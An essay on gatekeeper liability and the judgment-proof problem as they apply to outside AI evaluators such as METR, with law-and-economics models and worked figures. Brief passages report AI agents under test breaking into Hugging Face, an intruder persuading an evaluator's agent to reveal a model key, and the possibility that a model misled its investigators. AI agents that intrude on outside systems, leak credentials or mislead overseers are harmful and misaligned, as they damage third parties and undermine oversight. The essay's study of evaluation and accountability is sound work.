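# Gatekeeper Liability and the Judgment-Proof Problem for AI Evaluators and Developers

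## Who tests AI systems for danger, and what would liability ask of them?

Gatekeeper liability is a third party's legal responsibility for harm done by someone whose conduct it approved. Accountants who sign off false accounts can face it, as can laboratories that certify dangerous products. The judgment-proof problem limits every kind of liability, because defendants can't lose more than they own. A defendant with $1 million can lose only $1 million, whatever damages a court awards, and so has too little reason to prevent a larger harm. Lawyers and economists developed both ideas for older industries, and both now apply to testing AI models for danger. An AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests those models, or checks the developer's safety practices, and reports the result.

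A hypothetical evaluator has assets of $5 million. A developer pays it $500,000 to find out whether a new model could help an amateur break into computer networks. The evaluator tests the model and reports no dangerous capability, and the developer releases it. Four months later, an unskilled criminal uses the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. Patients are harmed, and the losses reach $100 million.

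It is unclear who would compensate the patients. The criminal has no money or cannot be found. The developer may have plenty of money, but it will cite the evaluator's report as proof that it took care. The evaluator missed a problem it might have caught, but the patients never hired it, never read its report and have probably never heard of it. Even if a court ordered the evaluator to hand over everything it owned, the patients would recover only five percent of their losses.

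### The evaluators in 2026

The organisations that do this work for the most capable ("frontier") models are few. The big developers have turned to a handful of small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, most of them non-profits, as CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The best documented is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It grew out of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced its independence in 2023, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

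Other kinds of organisation are starting to evaluate AI systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named two evaluators besides METR: SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, which does the work through its AI business, Faculty. Governments also have their own institutes, ten of which belong to an international network that has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the records of these exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but they found no record of it running a model. Sharing credit for a test therefore doesn't show that an institute ran the model.

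Evaluators sell or give away several services. One is a capability test, which measures what a model can do by giving it tasks. In June 2026, METR published a summary of such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, before the model's release. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were testing public models for their ability to speed up AI research. They warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

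Evaluators also offer a different product, a review of a developer's own safety case. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR checks the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is about the closest real equivalent to the hypothetical report of "no dangerous capability", though it is much more hedged.

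Evaluators also investigate accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another safety group. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI beforehand. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would.

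An evaluator's work depends on what the developer lets it see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot follow much of the reasoning behind them.

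The terms for outside evaluators are improving, at least for one evaluator at one company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions. SecureBio, on a lower access tier, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers.

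*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations as generally governed by bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and says the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. This matters for liability because, when an evaluator clears a system that turns out to be dangerous, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the evaluator was careless or the developer withheld a document that would have changed the evaluator's conclusion.

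### Budgets, fees and free tokens

The invented evaluator charges a fee, as auditors in most industries do. METR does not, and relies instead on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct, as METR explains in *Why donate?* This policy has a drawback because METR has to compete with those developers for staff, as its founder Beth Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts.

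METR's 2024 tax filing, which ProPublica reproduces under *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million, nearly all of it from contributions, expenses of $8.2 million and net assets of $5.4 million. The invented firm's $5 million is therefore realistic for the net assets of a leading evaluator at the end of 2024. METR has since grown. It raised $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), and its website names at least 25 technical staff. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, reports a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 on its *Funders* page. These sums are large for research charities but small in what CNBC calls a multitrillion-dollar industry. Even if METR had spent none of its $71 million, the money would not cover the invented hospital case.

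Donations do not cover everything, because frontier models are expensive to run. METR accepts what it calls significant free tokens from the companies it evaluates, tokens being the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model. In their report on the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI over six days on the premises, and they took no payment. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press item on a state senator's website, gives about the same figure. METR's entire spending in 2024 averaged about $135,000 per six days, so the credits were worth about three times what the whole organisation spent over the same length of time that year.

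The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the press item is slightly too generous in describing their tool as a model from the same family as the attackers. The other agents were instances of an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. They had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not have done it by hand. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that Sol misled them.

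Taking no money does not make an evaluator fully independent. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator that relies on a provider's credits as having partial control over its own work, since the provider can withdraw them. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They write that this affected judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. These pressures are not bribery, but they mean that a severe evaluator risks losing credits or access. The question for liability is whether an evaluator also has something to lose by being lax.

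### What an injured patient would have to prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay compensation. The most common is negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must prove four things, and the hospital patients would have trouble proving most of them.

Third parties who sue an evaluator for negligence must show that it owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to be careful towards them in particular. The evaluator clearly owes a duty to the developer that hired it, but it is much less certain whether it owes one to third parties. Without a duty, their negligence claim fails, however bad the testing was.

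To prove breach, a plaintiff must show that the evaluator took less care than a reasonably careful evaluator would have. Suppose the evaluator could have run a more thorough test for another $200,000, and that this would have cut the chance of a wrong clearance followed by harm from 2% to 1%. In medicine or accounting, a court deciding whether such an omission was careless would hear evidence about normal professional practice. AI evaluation has little established practice. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Tests for hacking ability may be better established, but an evaluator's lawyer would still quote her to argue that there was no clear standard to breach.

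The patients must show causation, usually by proving that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the evaluator had taken care. In the example, two of every hundred clearances end in harm after the ordinary test, and one does after the thorough test. The thorough test would therefore have prevented the harm in exactly half of the cases, which is not enough to meet that standard, so a strict judge would award the patients nothing. The evaluator could also argue that the developer would have released the model regardless, and that the criminal was the real cause of the harm.

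Finally they must show damage, that is, actual injury or loss. This at least is easy.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so plaintiffs don't have to prove breach. Blasting with explosives is the textbook case, and American courts apply a version of the rule to products with manufacturing defects. The patients would not need to show that the evaluator should have run the thorough test, but they would still have to prove that it caused their injuries.

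### Damages as a price

Lawyers tend to think of damages as compensation, but economists are at least as interested in damages as a price meant to induce care before harm occurs. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes will treat that harm as a cost of doing business and spend money to avoid it for as long as the spending is worth it.

In the case of the invented evaluator, with $100 million at stake, the ordinary test leaves an expected harm of $2 million (2% of $100 million). The thorough test reduces the expected harm to $1 million and costs $200,000, for a total of $1.2 million, so running it makes society $800,000 better off. The thorough test is worthwhile as long as the harm at stake is more than $20 million, since 1% of $20 million is $200,000. But an evaluator that faces no liability considers only the $200,000 cost, so it skips the thorough test.

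In theory, either legal rule can correct this. Under strict liability, the evaluator expects to pay $2 million without the thorough test and $1.2 million with it, so it chooses the test. Under negligence, the test reduces its expected cost from $2 million to $200,000, because a careful evaluator owes no damages. This assumes that the court knows what careful testing looks like and that the claimant can prove causation. American judges can make a similar comparison using the Hand formula, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under the formula, failing to take a precaution is a breach when the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Skipping the thorough test would therefore be a breach, because the test costs $200,000 and can be expected to prevent $1 million in harm.

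The two rules differ in the 1% of cases where a careful evaluator errs. Negligence leaves that loss with the patients, while strict liability moves it to the evaluator, which then expects to pay $1 million on a job that earns it $500,000. No sensible firm would take the job at that fee. It would have to charge more than $1.2 million before covering its ordinary costs, or stop testing dangerous models. A developer might pay the higher fee, or it might go without an evaluator if nothing obliges it to hire one.

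All of this assumes that the evaluator can pay. Liability deters carelessness only if the firm expects to pay the full damages, and a firm with $5 million cannot pay more than that.

### Harm in the test and harm after the clearance

One way an evaluator can hurt people is directly, while testing. The Hugging Face attack shows this danger, although the developer was running its own tests. As Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. An outside evaluator that ran the same agents with the same weak containment could have done the same damage. Evaluators also have security failures. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had persuaded one of its AI agents to reveal a key to a developer's models, then used about $600,000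 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free.

A claim over this kind of harm is fairly ordinary, because the evaluator ran the system and controlled its containment, and the victim can trace the damage back to the evaluator. The contract between evaluator and developer largely determines who finally bears the loss.

The hospital case belongs to the other kind, harm by a model that the evaluator wrongly cleared, which is the kind gatekeeper liability addresses. The evaluator missed a danger in a model that another company built, released and profited from, and a third person then did the harm. Careful containment would not have protected the patients. That would have required better testing and a way for a bad result to stop the release. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman made the second of these one of his conditions for holding gatekeepers liable.

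"Cleared" is also a stronger word than most evaluators would accept. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR insisted that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements and with no formal expectation that the results would inform a deployment decision. Its recent assessments carry much more weight, so they are a better target for a claimant. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to create safe harbours, which would legally protect people who test AI systems in good faith, provided that they follow established best practice and that the protection leaves no "liability gap". These conditions are easier to draft for an evaluator whose test goes wrong than for one whose test was too shallow to find anything, because the second case is a dispute about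 what best practice requires.

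## When does making an intermediary liable prevent wrongdoing?

If courts could make the criminal and the developer pay in full for the attack on the hospitals, nobody would have much reason to pursue the evaluator. Lawmakers mostly make third parties liable when penalties on the wrongdoer achieve too little. The oldest example is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) explains that employees are often judgment-proof, and that if they alone are liable, their employer has no reason to insist on care. Making the employer liable gives it a reason to prevent the harm, and it has more money than its employees and can supervise and dismiss them.

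Sometimes the employer can't pay either, or its managers are the people committing the wrong. Reinier Kraakman proposed in the 1980s that liability could then extend to outsiders such as accountants, lawyers and independent directors, whom he called gatekeepers. According to *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), their power comes from being able to disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Where an employer would threaten to fire people, a gatekeeper threatens to withhold its services. For example, an auditor may refuse to sign the accounts, or an investment bank may refuse to sell the shares.

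Making another party liable doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Kraakman cites the legal scholar Alan Sykes's warning that holding an employer liable is unlikely to reduce accidents if it can't observe its employees. It may even increase them, because the employees expect to pay less themselves. The same would be true of a gatekeeper that can't see what its client is doing.

### Why the smaller stake matters

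John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that it is sometimes easier to deter someone who helps with wrongdoing than the person who profits from it (Coffee, 2000, *Gatekeepers and the Concept of Auditor Independence*). Executives may gain a great deal from false accounts, and heavy penalties on their company also fall on shareholders who did nothing wrong. An outside gatekeeper who expects only a modest fee has much less reason to go along.

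Suppose an executive stands to make $20 million from false accounts and there is a 10% chance that someone will discover them. Only a penalty above $200 million would make the fraud unprofitable on average, and the executive doesn't have that much. The auditor earns $200,000 in profit from auditing the company. A penalty of slightly more than $2 million is enough to make the auditor prefer losing the client, and an audit firm can pay that.

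Gatekeeper liability stops preventing fraud if the gatekeeper has more at stake than its fee suggests, if it can't see the fraud, or if the executive can easily find a more obliging auditor. A gatekeeper that earns little from each client may also turn away honest ones, because it loses little by doing so. If the penalty were $100 million, an auditor who thought there was a 10% chance that a new client's books were false would face an expected loss of $1 million (10% of 10% of $100 million). It would refuse the client, even though nine out of ten such clients were honest.

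*Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) describes gatekeepers as working with a company to correct a false report before it goes out. If they fail, they resign or withhold their services, usually without explaining why. Whistleblowers instead tell the authorities or the public. Some are volunteers, some claim a share of the money the government recovers, and some have a legal duty to speak. Auditors of American public companies do both jobs, since a 1995 statute requires them to report illegal acts within the company and then to the SEC if the company doesn't respond properly. A whistleblower with a duty to speak can be punished for staying silent, but a gatekeeper who lets a fraud through may be liable for the fraud itself.

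### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman considered gatekeeper liability worthwhile when four conditions hold together:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter it.
2. Private incentives to guard the gate are missing or inadequate.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
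4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Penalties don't deter some misconduct, such as fraud by the managers of a failing company. Kraakman, drawing on work by Jennifer Arlen and William Carney, notes that managers who expect bankruptcy lie to save their own jobs, and a judgment against the company hardly affects them. By contrast, when a delivery company's drivers hit parked cars, the accidents are easy to trace and the company can pay for them, so making the bank that financed the vans liable would add little besides legal costs.

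An intermediary's incentive to prevent wrongdoing depends on whether it suffers when it fails to. A bar makes money on every drink, and the pedestrian whom a drunk customer later runs over may never have been inside, so many American states let the victim sue the bar. The legal scholar Stephen Choi argues in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* that businesses that certify goods for buyers often do suffer from their own failures. He thinks contracts alone should often give them adequate incentives to screen accurately, though he accepts that markets may fail. A laboratory that grades diamonds, for instance, has little to sell once dealers stop trusting its grades.

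Reliability is harder to secure. Coffee's ideal gatekeeper is one whose approval the law requires. The auditor of a listed company comes close, because a company can't stay on the public markets without audited accounts. But the company can look for a friendlier auditor, so the protection is only as good as the most lenient firm the market will accept. Kraakman regarded reliability as the main test when misconduct is intentional, since wrongdoers will avoid an honest gatekeeper if they can.

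Employers have been much worse gatekeepers for immigration law. In 1986 Kraakman used proposals to punish employers who hired unauthorised migrants as an example of third-party liability, and Congress enacted such penalties that year. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a later law review article, calls the effort to enlist employers a "chronic failure". The task is hard because a worker whom one employer turns away can try another, and an employer who doesn't look closely at the documents gains a worker. The article proposes giving victims, informants and others a financial reason to check on the employers.

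The difficulty of detecting wrongdoing varies just as widely. A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can call the doctor. A parcel carrier could stop shipments of counterfeit medicine only by opening millions of harmless parcels. Liability would make the carrier search far too many parcels or stop serving some customers.

A rule that makes gatekeepers liable only for what they knew can also give them a reason to avoid finding things out. Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, supports a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require gatekeepers to report mere suspicions to a regulator, in exchange for immunity if they act in good faith. But he finds the immunity hard to design. If it is narrow, a bank that reports a suspicion also creates evidence that it saw warning signs, and must investigate more thoroughly to escape liability. A broad immunity would let the bank file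 its report and stop investigating.

Liability can also make gatekeepers reluctant to take on useful work. Auditors have long resisted committing to detect fraud, and Cunningham blames the threat of liability for this kind of reluctance. He would add rewards for gatekeepers who do well. One version, which Assaf Hamdani and Kraakman proposed for independent directors, would let a director claim a payment after false accounts come to light by proving that she had done her job carefully. Under ordinary negligence law, careful work would only protect her from liability.

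Even if the four conditions are met, Tuch would still ask whether direct liability for the company and its staff could deter the wrongdoing at lower cost. He argues that gatekeeper liability is a supplement to direct liability, and that lawmakers should use it only if combining the two is more cost-effective than the alternatives. He thinks this is difficult, perhaps impossible, to show to the satisfaction of a sceptical policymaker, since it depends on many facts that are hard to establish, including how much fraud the gatekeeper would stop, how many honest clients it would refuse, and what the lawsuits would cost.

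### Reputation, consulting and Enron

Liability would be unnecessary if gatekeepers already had strong private reasons to be honest. Coffee's best-known work concerns one such reason, the need to protect what he calls reputational capital. An auditor builds up this stock of trust by serving many clients over many years, and it makes the auditor's signature worth paying for. By signing, the auditor pledges that trust to investors who can't check the accounts themselves. Judge Frank Easterbrook used this reasoning in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990) to conclude that two years of audit fees could not approach what the firm would lose if people thought it hid its clients' frauds.

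Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients and earns $200,000 a year in profit from each. One of them wants it to approve false accounts. If the firm refuses, it loses $200,000. If it agrees, there is a 10% chance that someone discovers the fraud and 50 other clients leave, taking $10 million in profit with them. The expected loss from agreeing is $1 million, so the firm refuses even if nobody could sue it.

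Suppose the same client also buys consulting services that bring the firm $5 million in profit. Refusing to sign now costs the firm $5.2 million, so a reputational loss of $1 million no longer deters it from signing. If discovery would also bring damages of $60 million, the expected cost of signing rises by $6 million to $7 million, and the firm still refuses. If a change in the law reduces the damages to $20 million, the expected cost falls to $3 million and the firm signs. Neither the consulting income nor the lower damages would have led the firm to sign by itself, because it would have refused if damages had stayed at $60 million, and without the consulting income it would have had only $200,000 to gain by signing.

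Coffee told the SEC that both changes had happened to American auditors. He listed four reasons why they had less to fear from the courts:

- In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits for aiding and abetting securities fraud, which had been plaintiffs' preferred way of suing accountants.
- A 1995 statute required plaintiffs to set out facts at the very start that strongly suggested fraud. This is particularly hard to do against an auditor, and some courts also began to demand something close to proof of actual knowledge.
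- The same statute generally limited each defendant to its own share of the blame. If investors lose $100 million and the company is bankrupt, an auditor with 10% of the responsibility pays $10 million, when it might previously have had to pay the whole amount.
- A 1998 statute effectively closed off lawsuits in state courts, where many plaintiffs had gone instead.

Lawsuits over accounting remained common, but accounting firms were rarely among the defendants. Coffee did not want to undo all of this, and supported limiting each defendant's liability to its own share of the blame.

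Meanwhile, auditors were selling their clients much more than audits. In a 2002 interview with the magazine Multinational Monitor, Coffee said it would once have been irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that provided less than 1% of its revenue. By then, he said, the audit had become a way to meet senior managers and sell them software and advice. In his view, the pressure came from how much more the firm hoped to sell, so even a client that bought little consulting could exert it. He therefore asked the SEC to cap each client's consulting fees at a fixed proportion of what it paid for the audit.

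Coffee's example for the SEC was Phar-Mor, a drugstore chain that went bankrupt in 1992. According to the account he cited, the chain's audit partner had missed out on extra profits in 1988 because he had sold too few of his firm's services. The next year the partner began selling services to relatives of the executive who later went to prison for the fraud. Coffee disclosed that he had been an expert witness for Phar-Mor's outside directors, but they had an obvious interest in blaming the auditors, so the case should not be given too much weight.

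The SEC testimony came sixteen months before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, so Coffee did not invent his explanation to fit that scandal. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for other services. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* describes the company as a "maddeningly idiosyncratic" case that can't by itself prove a general failure of governance. He points to a broader pattern in the 1990s, when going along with managers became less risky and more profitable for gatekeepers, while companies manipulated their earnings more and had to correct their accounts more often.

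The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 92 announcements of restated accounts in 1997 and 523 in the first nine months of 2005. But Congress had tightened the oversight of auditors in 2002, in response to Enron. Restatements rise when auditors let more errors through, and also when they start catching more of the old ones, so the increase is weak evidence for any one cause.

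Cunningham collects the main rival explanations of why auditors failed. One is that the industry had become concentrated. If clients have only a few large firms to choose from, a firm that damages its reputation loses fewer of them. Another is that an audit firm and its partners have different interests. Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so by Coffee's own test the firm should have been willing to lose it. But losing Enron would have been a disaster for the Houston partners who handled the account. I find this second explanation the most natural reading of the Enron numbers, and it doesn't require the firm as a whole to have been irrational.

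Evidence from ordinary audits, however, suggests that auditors are stricter with large clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) studied auditors' local offices, which should depend most on their large clients. Among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a larger client might not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the estimated items in accounts that managers can most easily adjust. The study attributed this caution to the auditors' wish to protect their reputations. But it used client size as a proxy for dependence, and an average over many audits can hide a few catastrophic failures.

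Reputation can also weaken for reasons unrelated to fees. According to Langenbucher's review in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), the market may be unable to see that a gatekeeper did bad work, and the value of a good name is volatile when investors are euphoric. Investors were euphoric in the late 1990s. The legal changes also applied to auditors across the United States at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. Coffee's explanation fits the timing, but so do the stock market boom and the growth of consulting.

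Scholars agree more about the value of reputation than about what should reinforce it. Some would keep the negligence standard and supplement it with public oversight. Others, citing the conduct of credit rating agencies before 2008, want modified strict liability. Coffee proposed a version capped at a multiple of the gatekeeper's revenue from the client. Frank Partnoy would let gatekeepers agree by contract to bear a percentage of the client's damages, with a minimum set by law.

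### Who pays when the gatekeeper is liable

Gatekeepers charge clients for the cost of liability, and *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) examines the effects of these higher fees. A gatekeeper that can't tell which clients are dishonest has to charge all of them more, which may drive away honest clients rather than wrongdoers.

Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients, each paying the hypothetical evaluator's fee of $500,000. Five of them will each cause $10 million of liability, but the gatekeeper can't tell which five. It expects to pay $50 million, so it adds $500,000 to every fee. Some honest clients leave because the approval is worth less to them than the new fee of $1 million. The dishonest clients stay because their schemes depend on the approval. The gatekeeper must then spread the same $50 million over fewer clients, so it raises the fee again and more honest clients leave. If 45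 left after the first increase and 25 after the second, the fee would rise from $1 million to about $1.41 million and then to about $2.17 million.

| Honest clients | Dishonest clients | Liability added to each fee | Total fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 50 | 5 | about $909,000 | about $1,409,000 |
| 25 | 5 | about $1,667,000 | about $2,167,000 |

The dishonest share of the clientele has risen from 5% to almost 17%, and the gatekeeper hasn't prevented a single wrong. Economists call this adverse selection. It depends on honest clients being able to do without approval. If the law requires them to have it, they must pay the higher fee or give up the activity, for example by taking their company off the stock market. The result would also be different if approval were worth less to dishonest clients than to honest ones, because the higher fee would then drive out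 the dishonest clients instead.

Hamdani also recognises that liability gives the gatekeeper a reason to check its clients more closely. Suppose it could spend $100,000 on checking each client and identify four of the five wrongdoers. The checks would cost $10 million and save $40 million in liability. The gatekeeper would turn those four away and spread the $20 million cost of the checks and the remaining liability over the other 96 clients, adding about $208,000 to each fee. Fewer honest clients would leave, and the gatekeeper would no longer help four of the wrongdoers. Without liability, it would have no financial reason to spend the $10 million. Whether the rule does good or harm therefore depends largely on how well the gatekeeper can detect wrongdoing and at what cost, which was also one of Kraakman's conditions.

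The example assumes that the gatekeeper can pay $50 million, since a poorer one would charge only for what it could lose. It also assumes that the gatekeeper charges a fee it can raise, but METR doesn't charge developers. Kraakman discusses a related problem with cities and certain non-profits, which don't face ordinary market pressures. Making a business pay for all the harm it causes leads it to operate on the right scale, but these bodies might do too much or too little. He suggests that a negligence rule might suit them better than strict vicarious liability. An evaluator funded by donations would have to either test fewer models or ask its donors to cover the risk.

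## Why does liability lose its force when the harm exceeds the assets?

Hamdani's gatekeeper raised its fees because it expected to pay the full $50 million. A gatekeeper with only $5 million would have a much smaller cost to pass on to its clients and much less reason to check them. J. S. Summers published an early analysis of defendants who cannot pay in full in 1983, and Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) set out what became the standard model. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

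### Shavell's model

A potential injurer chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. An accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm h. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar of care reduces the probability by less than the one before. The injurer has assets y, which may be smaller than h.

To simplify, Shavell assumes that victims can do nothing to protect themselves and that the harm is a fixed amount, so care affects only the chance of an accident. He also assumes that courts always find the injurer and correctly judge how careful it was. Care is "non-monetary", meaning that it takes effort or causes inconvenience but doesn't reduce the injurer's assets, as when a driver slows down for a bend. The version that follows also assumes that injurers are risk-neutral, so they consider only their average costs.

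Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, is where the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. Formally, −p′(x)h = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability of harm changes as care increases. Below x*, another dollar of care would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, and above x* it would prevent less.

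Under strict liability, an injurer with ample assets pays h after every accident. Its own costs are then also x + p(x)h, so it chooses x*. An injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm can lose only y, and it minimises a different sum:

x + p(x)y

Suppose an injurer spends x on care, the probability of harm is p(x), and its assets y are less than the harm h. It stops adding care where −p′(x)y = 1. Because y is less than h, more care would still be worth its cost to society at that point. The poorer the injurer is, the less care it takes, and if its assets are low enough it takes none.

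Under negligence, unlike strict liability, an injurer that takes due care owes nothing after an accident. Suppose courts set due care at x*. The injurer can comply, which costs x*, or it can take less care and risk losing y. If it takes less, it will choose the same level of care as under strict liability, so it compares x* with the minimum of x + p(x)y.

Under negligence, an injurer whose assets just equal the harm will take due care. Due care costs it x*, while carelessness would cost at least x* + p(x*)h, the lowest value that x + p(x)h can take. Because of this difference, assets can fall somewhat below h before carelessness becomes cheaper. Over that range, negligence still produces full care, but strict liability does not. Below a critical level of assets, care under negligence drops from x* to the lower level that strict liability produces. Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof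 problem is less severe under negligence, because due care removes the threat of liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only makes paying less likely.

### The evaluator's reason to run the better test

The invented evaluator has only two levels of care, an ordinary test and a thorough one. The thorough test costs $200,000 more and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. If the harm would be $50 million, half of what the hospital attack cost, the thorough test is worth $500,000 to society (1% of $50 million), so the evaluator should run it.

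But the evaluator has only $5 million, so its expected loss without the thorough test is $100,000. The test costs $200,000 and reduces that loss to $50,000 under strict liability or to nothing under negligence, so the evaluator saves money by skipping it under either rule. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for evaluators with different assets, including the $200,000 when they run the thorough test.

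| Assets | Strict liability, ordinary test | Strict liability, thorough test | Negligence, ordinary test | Negligence, thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $15 million | $300,000 | $350,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $20 million | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| $50 million | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

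The thorough test pays for itself once the evaluator has $20 million in assets under strict liability, or $10 million under negligence. An evaluator with $15 million would therefore run it only under negligence.

Neither threshold depends on the size of the harm once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, so liability gives a small firm no more reason to prevent a global catastrophe than a large accident. If the model could help someone do $2 trillion of damage, the thorough test would be worth $20 billion to society, but running it would still save the evaluator with $5 million only $50,000 in expected liability.

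The thresholds depend on what the test costs. If the thorough test cost $2 million and still reduced the risk by one percentage point, they would rise to $200 million and $100 million. If METR held all of the $71 million it recently raised and could lose it in court, strict liability would give it a reason to pay up to $710,000 for that reduction. This is well above $50,000, but very little if the harm at stake is $2 trillion.

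Shavell's injurer cares only about money, but real evaluators have other reasons to be thorough. METR exists to find dangerous capabilities, and its staff would presumably be horrified to miss one. Small evaluators may therefore be careful even though, by this calculation, the threat of damages would add little to the motives they already have and would do little to restrain an evaluator that lacked them.

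### When care costs money

Thorough testing, unlike slowing down for a bend, uses up money on computing time and salaries, and whatever an evaluator spends on it is no longer there for victims to collect. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it minimises x + p(x)(y − x), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and y is its assets before that spending. Beard (1990) showed that such a firm might take too much care. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains why. Victims would have taken each dollar spent on care with probability p(x), so on average that dollar costs the firm only 1 − p(x), and the victims in effect subsidise its spending on safety.

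Suppose a firm has $2 million and runs a 50% risk of causing $1.9 million of harm. It could reduce the risk to 40% by spending $200,000, which is slightly wasteful because the precaution prevents only $190,000 of expected harm. Without the precaution, the firm expects to pay $950,000. With it, the firm has $1.8 million left and a 40% chance of losing it all, so its expected cost, including the precaution, is $920,000. The firm therefore buys the precaution, and the victims bear part of the cost because they would collect $100,000 less if the harm occurred.

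This effect is large only if accidents are likely. An evaluator that runs the thorough test still has a 1% chance of losing everything, so the subsidy on the $200,000 it spends is worth $2,000. That lowers the threshold under strict liability from $20 million to $19.8 million. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) also notes that excessive care would not arise when the probability of an accident is low. Beard's point is correct, but it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

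Economist Richard MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) found that the ranking of the two liability rules can also reverse depending on whether care costs money. Injurers who can't pay in full take more care under negligence if care is non-monetary, as in Shavell's model, but more under strict liability if it costs money. The second result holds for companies as well as for people who dislike risk.

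Friehe (2007) points out in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* that MacMinn uses a narrower version of negligence than Shavell. Shavell's careless injurer is liable for every accident, but MacMinn's is liable only for harm its negligence caused, so it owes nothing for an accident that would have happened even if it had been careful. MacMinn's version is closer to how courts work, because claimants must prove causation.

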